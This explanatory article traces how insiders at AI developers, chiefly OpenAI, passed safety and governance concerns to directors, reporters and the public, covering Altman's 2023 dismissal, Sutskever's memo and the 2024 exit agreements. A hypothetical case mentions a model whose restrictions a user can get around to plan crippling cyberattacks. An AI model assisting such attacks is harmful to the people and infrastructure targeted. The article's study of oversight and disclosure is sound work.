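# How insiders at AI developers disclose safety concerns through informal channels

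## What informal disclosure is and why AI safety information travels this way

In the summer of 2023, an OpenAI director overheard someone at a dinner party mention the company's venture fund, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in TBPN Digest (2025). The directors then asked who owned the fund and learned that it was Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI said he held legal control only temporarily, to get the fund running quickly, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*.

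Informal disclosure is the passing of non-public information about a company through personal contact, private messages, social media or the press, outside any formal channel for reporting concerns. A formal channel is a person, body or procedure designated to receive concerns, such as a manager, a hotline, a board committee or a regulator. Much of what outsiders know about safety failures at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, reached them informally, as did some of what the companies' own directors know. In one case, information shared at a dinner reached people with the power to act on it, although nobody there was trying to report anything, as far as the published accounts show.

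Whistleblowing is a narrower idea than disclosure. *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article by Near and Miceli that researchers still cite, defines it as the "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employers' control, to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". A leak is any release of confidential information without permission, whatever the motive.

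These categories overlap. An engineer who calls the company hotline about a skipped safety test is blowing the whistle through a formal channel without leaking anything. If she tells a director about the test at a party, hoping he will do something, she is blowing the whistle informally. A colleague who complains about it to his flatmate has made an informal disclosure and probably a leak, but he is not a whistleblower on Near and Miceli's definition, because the flatmate can do nothing about the test. A designer who sends a gadget site pictures of an unreleased product has leaked without exposing any wrongdoing.

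Researchers disagree about what counts as whistleblowing. Some scholars whom Near and Miceli reviewed counted only complaints made outside the organisation, while others also counted internal complaints to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both kinds. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a definition that covers only disclosures "outside the normal channels", which would exclude the hotline caller. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* objects to counting only an organisation's members as whistleblowers, since customers, consultants and auditors also see wrongdoing. That objection has some force in AI, where developers let outside evaluators (people or organisations not on their staff) test models before release. The anti-corruption group Transparency International uses a definition, quoted in *Whistleblowing in financial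 practice*, that covers "hazardous" activities as well as illegal ones. Including hazardous activities matters a good deal for AI safety, because a dangerous practice may be legal.

### Remarks, tips and documents

Someone who makes an accidental remark may not realize that the information matters or that the listener lacks it, so disclosure depends on the listener noticing and asking further. A private tip is deliberate, because the speaker has chosen whom to tell, but it can sound the same to the listener as an accidental remark. Windows Central, also following the Wall Street Journal, describes what looks like a private tip. After an OpenAI board meeting, an employee told an independent director that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 model in India without proper approval from the joint safety board. TBPN Digest places the same exchange in a hallway, which leaves open how deliberate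 it was.

Handing over documents differs from raising a concern in conversation because the receiver can check the documents. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, said in an interview that appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* that two executives had told the board they could not trust Altman and had backed this up with "screenshots and documentation". She added that they had since tried to play down what they said, which is much harder to do with a screenshot than with a conversation. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that a law firm's review had found that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security. His statement did not address her specific claims. Supplying documents is also the riskiest form of disclosure, because a company can often trace who opened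 or copied a file.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as the form it takes. A director can question executives, order an inquiry or vote to replace the chief executive, and information that goes to a director stays inside the company. An outside expert has none of these powers but may be able to tell a worried person whether the concern is sound and where to take it. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, went to both. The episode outline in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* lists conversations with AI experts and then one with an OpenAI director.

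A reporter has no authority over the company, and nobody can take a story back once it is out, but publication can bring in people who do have authority. Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, went public in 2018 about the harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article written after that affair, Katyal counts him among the first few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements, and credits him with setting off a series of federal inquiries.

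### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Nobody outside an AI company can test a model that the company has not released, whereas anyone can sample the river below a factory. The company keeps the results of its internal tests on its own servers, and a security lapse may leave no trace that an outsider could find. After release, outside researchers can test the product, but they still cannot see which tests the developer ran beforehand or how its staff interpreted the results.

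*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed safety and security practices and testing before deployment among the subjects on which the public lacks information. It recommended whistleblower protection, along with outside evaluations and public reporting, as ways to learn more than developers choose to publish.

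In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that often only the people who helped make a model can identify its risks. Governments could get some of the same information by requiring safety evaluations, audits, registration or incident reports, but the United States had mostly not done so when they wrote in June 2025, before California's SB 53 on frontier AI became law. Bullock and Arnold also doubt that such requirements would make insiders redundant. They point out that regulators have watched securities trading closely for decades, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission has still paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. This is decent evidence that insiders know things inspectors miss, but weaker evidence for informal disclosure in particular, because the payments rewarded people who went to a regulator through a formal programme.

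### Misconduct and lawful risk

Insiders disclose both misconduct, in which someone has broken a law, a rule or a promise or has deceived people entitled to the truth, and lawful risks that an employee thinks are too great. The two are often mixed, as in a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal evaluation then finds that a user can, with some effort, get around the model's restrictions and make it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to defeat, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results.

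Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this would be illegal, though a resourceful prosecutor might secure a conviction after a disaster. Misrepresenting the results is deception, and therefore misconduct, even if it is legal. Releasing the model with weak safeguards, had the company been open about them, would be a risk that the law may well permit. An employee could reasonably object to either the deception or the release.

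The same division came up in court in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his testimony is not evidence that the events took place. His reasoning still holds up, because deceiving the people who are supposed to check a product is wrong regardless of how dangerous the product is.

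It is harder to say whether disclosing a lawful risk counts as whistleblowing. For Near and Miceli, a member who merely suggests improvements to practices he dislikes is not blowing the whistle; he must believe that the organisation has no right to act as it does. They concede that illegitimacy is "in the eye of the beholder". An AI researcher may sincerely believe that no company has the right to go ahead with a launch she thinks reckless, while her manager, just as sincerely, sees an ordinary disagreement about product strategy. But a company cannot make decisions if every such disagreement goes over the manager's head, a danger Near and Miceli take seriously. Bullock and Arnold worry instead that a very broad right to disclose could let disgruntled employees take trade secrets to competitors.

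Where an employee can report a concern depends partly on whether it involves law-breaking. Reports of law-breaking have obvious recipients, and in mid-2025 they were the only reports that California's general whistleblower statute protected. An employee worried about a lawful risk had less protection and no obvious office to contact.

### What a board can know

A board of directors oversees the people who run a company, and its most important power is to hire and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the directors act in the interest of shareholders. A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, as Schizer explained to the jury.

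OpenAI combined the two forms by placing a nonprofit board above a business that sold products and took investors' money. In Toner's account, the board's job was to put the company's public-good mission ahead of profit. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until November 2023, said in testimony to the same court that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". The mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, so safety was part of the directors' core duty. Unlike the directors of an ordinary software firm, who would mostly consider what an unsafe product might cost the firm, they had to consider how it might harm everyone else and be ready to lose money to prevent that harm. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the for-profit business, and in May 2026 Taylor chaired both, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

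Directors need good information to carry out a duty of that kind. Outside directors do not sit in on product meetings or read the staff's messages, and most of what they learn comes from management. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". McCauley similarly said that the structure worked only if the leadership kept the board informed. By late 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Labenz's story, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, suggests that directors could be poorly informed even without any deceit. By his account, the one director he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it, even though Labenz, an outside tester, already had access.

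When a concern is about the chief executive, official reports to the board pass through him. An employee can bypass him by talking to a director in a hallway. This gives directors a strong reason to listen to informal remarks, but it does not make them reliable. Chance remarks and private tips are a skewed sample, made up mostly of what people with access or a grievance happen to mention, and a director who hears nothing for a month cannot tell from that whether the tests were run properly. Toner acknowledged that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident. She and her colleagues relied on a pattern they believed they saw over years.

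### Exit, voice and the cost of speaking

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty slows exit and gives voice time to work. He later explained that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty was present, whereas voice takes time and effort and sometimes money. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as a form of voice. A conversation with a friend or trusted colleague is about the least demanding form, since it takes an evening, commits the speaker to nothing, and lets her find out whether others share the worry. A complaint to a regulator is far more demanding, since it creates a written record and may involve lawyers. People with concerns therefore probably start with informal conversations.

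Employment contracts can discourage both voice and exit. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. Vested equity is company shares, or similar units, that an employee has already earned. If the company can attach conditions to that equity when someone leaves, leaving can put past pay at risk. Bullock and Arnold point out that such contracts can silence people even where a court would refuse to enforce them, because few employees want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Employees also fear retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer inflicts because someone raised a concern.

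Insiders consider whether speaking up will change anything, as well as the risk to themselves. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80% of respondents named the prospect of changing something as one of their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Civil servants of that period were in a very different position from AI researchers with equity, so the figures will not apply exactly. They do suggest why an insider might move on from friends, who are safe to talk to but can change nothing, to a director, who can. A regulator is a less obvious next step when the risk is lawful and the employee cannot tell whether any agency has the power to intervene.

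## What OpenAI's directors learned by chance and in private, 2022 to 2023

By autumn 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked there full time. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, were independent directors. These three repeatedly found out late about things that people inside the company already knew.

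Most of the detail about their discoveries comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of participants for a 2025 book. They were not under oath when they spoke to her, but Musk's lawsuit later required several of them to testify under oath. His lawyers took a deposition, a recorded interview under oath before trial, from Sutskever on 1 October 2025. In May 2026 jurors in Oakland watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and heard Sutskever and Altman in person. Sworn witnesses can still be mistaken or self-serving, but they risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can ask how they know what they claim, which mattered a great deal in Sutskever's case.

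### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 approvals

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board beforehand and that directors learned of the launch on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony warrants caution, but Toner had given much the same account two years before the trial.

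OpenAI's managers may simply have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to mention to the board. Staff reportedly thought of it as a "low-key research preview", and developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. One way to check is to look at what else managers took to directors that autumn. The silence about ChatGPT would look odd if board meetings regularly covered products of similar size, but not if they mostly covered money.

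In December 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the company's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. The safety board reviewed models before release. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the safety board had approved only one of the three. The other two were reportedly a feature that let users fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own tasks, and one that deployed it as a personal assistant.

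Toner asked for paperwork, as any director can, and it didn't match what Altman had told the board. No published account says that anyone tipped her off. This is the best-supported of the board's early discoveries because it rests on a record that someone could check. The record shows that Altman's statement was wrong, but not that he knew it. Toner's testimony leaves some room for an honest mistake. She described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, and a slapdash process makes people more likely to be confused about what has passed review. Toner does not think confusion explains the pattern. In the 2024 interview, she said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", which left the board unable to judge how well those processes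 worked.

### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval that same winter. Altman and Brockman then sat through a board meeting of about six hours without mentioning it, according to TBPN Digest. McCauley, one of the directors, heard about it in the hallway afterwards. In the fullest account, an employee pulled her aside as she left and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. If that is right, the employee approached her deliberately, though with a question, and the word "breach" suggests that staff had already been discussing the test among themselves. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, later said that the review requirement had been "completely ignored".

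Hagey writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4, while according to a later account it released an early version of ChatGPT. The accounts also differ on whether this was the same meeting at which Altman vouched for the three enhancements. In either version, McCauley probably heard about the test within weeks, early enough for directors to ask questions before the model was released.

Without the hallway remark, the director might not have heard about the test, since management had not raised it during a six-hour board meeting, the obvious occasion to do so. But she could not learn from the remark how serious the lapse was or what Altman knew. His silence at the meeting counts against him only if he knew about the test at the time. Some later coverage has exaggerated the episode. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) presented it as an "untold India link" behind the dismissal.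 TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* more cautiously calls it one of several red flags. The board did not dismiss Altman until almost a year later, so the test can hardly have been decisive by itself.

Some employees wrote to directors openly. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, Jan Leike, who later co-led a safety team with Sutskever, e-mailed board members that OpenAI had been "going off the rails on its mission". He complained that the company put product and revenue first, AI capabilities second and safety third. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, took a memo about security to the board. McCauley e-mailed her fellow directors that they should be increasing their scrutiny. Leike's e-mail gave directors a researcher's judgement of the company's priorities but, unlike the hallway remark, no specific event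 to look into.

### Who owned the Startup Fund

In the summer of 2023, an OpenAI director overheard a remark at a dinner party about the company's $175 million Startup Fund. OpenAI had announced the fund in 2021, but the independent directors did not know that Altman owned it. Accounts of the remark vary slightly. TBPN Digest says only that the fund was mentioned, while Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, writes that the director learned money was not going to the investors who should have received it. The board then spent months getting an answer about who owned the fund, about two years after it was announced.

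Altman's ownership of the fund mattered because, according to Toner, he kept describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. Its executives first told directors that the arrangement was a temporary tax measure, and later that the fund had been quicker to set up that way. The company gave the second explanation publicly in February 2024, and Altman gave up control of the fund that spring.

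Altman testified in May 2026 that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had "temporarily" been its general partner, the person or firm that controls a fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity and giving the role to anyone else would have caused tax problems, as Lopatto reported from the courtroom.

The change from a tax explanation to one about speed apparently looked like evasion to the directors, but both explanations can be true. If giving the job to any executive with equity created a tax problem, Altman's name was the quickest one to use. The evidence that he personally profited is also weak. TBPN Digest reports that he took no management fees and no carried interest, the share of profits that normally goes to whoever runs a fund. However, his description of himself as someone without equity needed a qualification. According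 to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him at trial for telling the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without disclosing an indirect interest through another company.

None of this explains why the independent directors had to discover the arrangement themselves. An owner who makes nothing from a fund still decides who runs it, and a board that is supposed to watch for conflicts of interest would want to know who that owner is. The overheard remark started the inquiry, but the slow and shifting answers damaged the board's trust more than the remark had. If a director had acted on the remark alone, they would probably have accused Altman of enriching himself, which was probably false based on the published evidence.

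### Murati, Sutskever and the memos

Hagey reports that Murati first took her complaints about Altman's management to Altman himself. One was that Brockman, who nominally reported to her, regularly went around her to Altman. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until she made clear that she did not intend to share her feedback with the board. Sutskever later described this in a section of his memo headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". If the account is accurate, it shows why a senior executive would stop raising concerns through the normal route. But it is Murati's account, and Sutskever testified that he never asked the human resources executive about it.

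In late September 2023 Sutskever e-mailed Toner to ask whether she could talk the next day. They rarely spoke outside board meetings. According to a passage from Hagey reproduced in lennxa's *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, he hesitated for some time on the call and then said, "You should talk to Mira more." Toner did, and heard Murati's complaints. Sutskever then told Toner about his own. Toner supported this part of the account under oath, testifying that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point for Altman's dismissal (Fortune, 2026).

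Al-Sibai, again following Hagey, reports that the directors told Sutskever they had worried he might be a spy sent to test their loyalty to Altman. The worry was reasonable, because when an executive who has worked beside the chief executive for years suddenly offers to share doubts about him, a director has little to go on except the executive's manner. Documents would help, and the directors asked for some.

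Sutskever said in his deposition and at trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He said he had not acted because it "was not feasible" while most directors were friendly with Altman. That changed when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, he gave a narrower account. He said he had first discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote the memo in response. The independent directors had therefore secretly requested the evidence from a colleague who already wanted Altman removed.

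The 52-page memo about Altman accused him on its first page of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman. Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati. Some of the material was photographed with a phone, apparently so that nothing would show up on company devices. Al-Sibai reports that both Murati and Sutskever sent large files to directors. Sutskever said in his deposition that he sent the memo himself and had probably shown it to Murati, though he did not definitely remember doing so.

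Sutskever sent the memo in an e-mail that deleted itself because he was worried that the memos would leak. When asked what he thought would happen if they did, he could name only a "generalized concern". He said he had kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". One director later recalled that Sutskever was "terrified". These precautions protected him and Murati, but they also meant that the board was preparing to dismiss Altman based on a document that he had not seen and could not answer, and that the directors were not supposed to keep.

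It is unclear whether Murati supported removing Altman. She testified that he told different people opposite things, that he was "creating chaos", and that he had at times deceived her, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts can be true if she discussed the idea without supporting it. She later said that the board had asked for feedback and she had given it accurately. The directors may have mistaken that feedback for a call to dismiss him.

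### Second-hand evidence

Sutskever's deposition is the best public evidence of how reliable the memos were. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memos with him section by section and asked how he knew what he had written. He repeatedly answered that Murati had told him.

One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which later came up in expert testimony about what a board can tolerate. According to the memo, Altman told Murati that the company's legal side had said the model did not need to go through the joint safety board. When she checked with Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, he replied on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Asked under oath whether Altman had been telling her the truth, Murati answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

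Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her and what Kwon had written back, but Sutskever did not. He had not spoken to Kwon, and in October 2025 he still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." Kwon's message is also milder than some retellings. Al-Sibai writes that Kwon denied ever making the assertion, but Kwon wrote that he was confused about where Altman had got the idea, which is compatible with a misunderstanding. An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal".

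Other claims reached Sutskever through more people. The memo stated that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Altman has always denied that Y Combinator fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between the two organisations, although some former partners there have given reporters a harsher account. A damaging claim about Brockman's earlier career also came from Murati alone. When Eddy asked why he had not checked it with Brockman, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

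Sutskever did not disown the memo. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He thought second-hand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation". The memo had suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up and recalled no discussion of it among the directors. He called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience.

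The directors could have slowed down. They might have put specific questions to Altman in writing and compared his answers with the company's records, roughly as Toner had done with the GPT-4 approvals. But they had reason to think they had little time. Toner has said that Altman was by then lying to other directors to force her off the board, after she published an article in October 2023 that criticized OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had found the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. Within weeks, he was giving her confidential evidence against Altman, and she had a personal stake in the outcome of the conflict. The evidence could still have been true, but the directors had good reason to want someone outside the dispute to check it.

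### Why the evidence did not persuade anyone else

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. The announcement the next day said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It did not mention GPT-4, India, the Startup Fund or the memos. A day later Fortune (2023) still called the reason a mystery, and the investor Ron Conway had described the dismissal as a "Board coup".

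The investors with the most money at stake knew just as little. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and heard about the dismissal moments before it happened. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, later said that he could not get anything out of anybody. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and OpenAI investor, made calls to find out whether Altman had committed an obvious offence such as embezzlement or sexual harassment. He found nothing, because the directors' complaint was about years of small misstatements rather than a single serious offence.

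Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to leave if they did neither. Murati, by then interim chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence, but she confirmed under oath that she still pressed the board for a fuller justification. The directors could hardly read out the screenshots in front of her colleagues. The exchange about GPT-4 Turbo was a private conversation between her and Kwon, so describing it in any detail would have identified her. A vaguer description would have sounded like the public statement that everyone was already complaining about.

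While the directors kept quiet, Altman and his allies gave their own explanation. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This account is also second-hand. The directors weakened their own position too. In Sutskever's sworn account, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible position for a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity, but the directors were asking staff who had heard no reason for the dismissal to accept the possible loss of their company as well.

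Employees also stood to lose money. An investment firm, Thrive, was about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have allowed employees to sell shares. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and signaled that the money depended on his return. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought him back, and the board did so less than five days after dismissing him.

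The directors might still have lost even if they had been able to show their evidence. Murati and Sutskever knew that evidence best, since she had provided the screenshots and he had written the memo, yet both signed the letter. Murati testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said that he had changed sides because he thought the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Showing the memos to everyone else might have moved some employees, and Microsoft might at least have paused before offering jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. But it would not have removed the threat to the company, which had been enough to change Murati's and Sutskever's minds.

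The directors could also have disclosed more than they did. Toner had established the facts about the GPT-4 approvals from documentation, and the board had learned who owned the Startup Fund by asking the company. Publishing these facts would not have exposed Murati or Sutskever as sources, because they did not depend on her screenshots or his memo. The board was following legal advice in saying so little, and details might have invited a lawsuit. Still, when Toner gave examples in May 2024, they changed how at least some observers saw the dismissal. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, wrote that the original lack of clear reasons had made Altman look like the victim of "clumsy amateurs", but that the firing was no surprise to him if Toner's allegations were true.

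### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

At trial Altman refused to accept that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He said no when Molo asked whether he told lies to advance his business interests. Asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he answered, "I do not think so," according to extracts in *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. When Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

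The agreement of four witnesses is some evidence, but it is weaker than if each had reached the same view separately. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati, and the directors relied on both. Toner's check of the GPT-4 approvals and the board's inquiry into the fund did not depend on either of them. The witnesses' interests also differ. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Sutskever founded one too, but when he testified he still held a valuable stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by damaging it. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors, because the suit was about OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins.

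The closest thing to an official finding came from the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's reconstituted board hired after the departing directors insisted on an inquiry. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman could remain as chief executive. In the roughly 800 words it published, it acknowledged a "breakdown in trust". To counter Toner, OpenAI has cited the review's finding that concerns about safety and security did not drive Altman's dismissal. According to the company statement that Meyer quotes, the review also ruled out, as reasons for the dismissal, concerns about how fast OpenAI was moving, its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners.

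These findings contradict Toner less than they seem to. She testified that the dismissal had no single cause and came from a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. A false report about a safety approval can alarm a director who doesn't believe the product is dangerous. If Altman misreported the approvals, the board had a reason to act even if GPT-4 was safe. The review's conclusion, at least as OpenAI has quoted it, does not establish whether he misreported them.

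Six people close to the inquiry have alleged that its design limited what it would reveal. One employee said that the investigators asked only about the days around the dismissal, not about Altman's longer record. Others kept their concerns to themselves because they did not trust the arrangements for anonymity. Lawyers involved in the inquiry defended it as independent and careful. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the two new directors in charge. But he said he had been too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

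WilmerHale's lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally and did not write a report. According to a person close to the inquiry, the decision not to write one was made partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor has said that the briefings made a formal written report unnecessary. Employees who had demanded to see the old board's reasons in November 2023 therefore could not read the new board's reasons either.

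## How OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had documents but did not publish them. Six months later, former employees gave a reporter OpenAI's exit contracts, which set out what people had to promise when they left if they wanted to keep pay they had already earned. The company changed its policy within a week.

### How the agreement worked

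OpenAI paid its staff partly in Profit Participation Units, which work much like shares and for many employees were worth more than their salary. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, explained the arrangement in a series of posts, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI*. New employees signed paperwork agreeing that if they left, the company would cancel their units, including vested ones, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader had little reason to worry about this requirement. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given it much thought.

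When employees left, the release turned out to be a long contract with a non-disparagement clause that never expired. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that tries to identify who had signed, quotes the wording. Employees had to refrain from derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". If they broke these promises, they were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

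The clause covered even trivial criticism. In Piper's example, a former employee could in principle have breached it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had seven days to sign the exit documents, although the original paperwork allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Another employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be able to sell them. Because OpenAI was private, staff could sell only at tender offers, occasional sales that the company arranged. If he could never take part in one, his units would be worth very little to him.

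A court probably would not have enforced all these terms. One former employee who had signed later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But the secrecy clause made it hard for former colleagues to share information or split the cost of a lawsuit.

The secrecy also misled outsiders, who might reasonably have concluded from how rarely former staff criticised OpenAI that they had few complaints. Those who knew otherwise could not say so without breaking the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, some of whom had moved to government AI institutes or to organisations that test models.

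### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in the spring of 2024 without signing the exit agreement. TIME put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and The New York Times put it at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo said it was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

If the equity was exactly 85% of the family's wealth, they had about $2 million in total by the Times figure and would have kept about $300,000 if he lost the equity. By TIME's figure, they had about $2.35 million and would have kept about $350,000.

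In return he got only limited freedom to speak. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from describing internal test results or unreleased models. He could say that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle very advanced AI responsibly, and he could criticize its public actions. If he had signed the exit agreement, such criticism might have exposed him to a claim for damages.

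He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he wanted to be able to criticize the company in the future, but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet" and was a bit scared of media attention. He didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Most people in that position would probably take the money, since the loss is large and certain and they may never use the freedom to criticize.

Nearly all departing employees apparently signed the agreement. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused before Kokotajlo. He may not have been the first, because three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, have said they are not bound by the agreement, which they either declined or never received.

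### From a forum thread to Vox

The LessWrong discussion began when a user called simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders should compensate Kokotajlo. The user later said he had written the post in ten minutes. Kokotajlo replied with the 85% figure, which spread widely on social media.

Readers of the thread still did not know what OpenAI's paperwork said. One commenter assumed Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, which people normally lose when they quit. Another guessed employees could cash out their vested equity only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, but was "really not confident". Kokotajlo's remarks established that refusing to sign could be very expensive, which gave a reporter good reason to ask for the documents.

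Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week, and people were asking why former employees said so little about OpenAI. Piper wrote, in a passage Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, that she had seen the exit agreement and that even acknowledging its existence violated it. Former employees had shared the evidence with her at what she called significant personal cost.

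At 3:14 that afternoon, Soumith Chintala, a well-known AI engineer at Meta, posted that holding earned stock "hostage" in this way was not normal. By 7:30, several former OpenAI employees had privately confirmed the story to him and said this was why they never said anything negative about the company.

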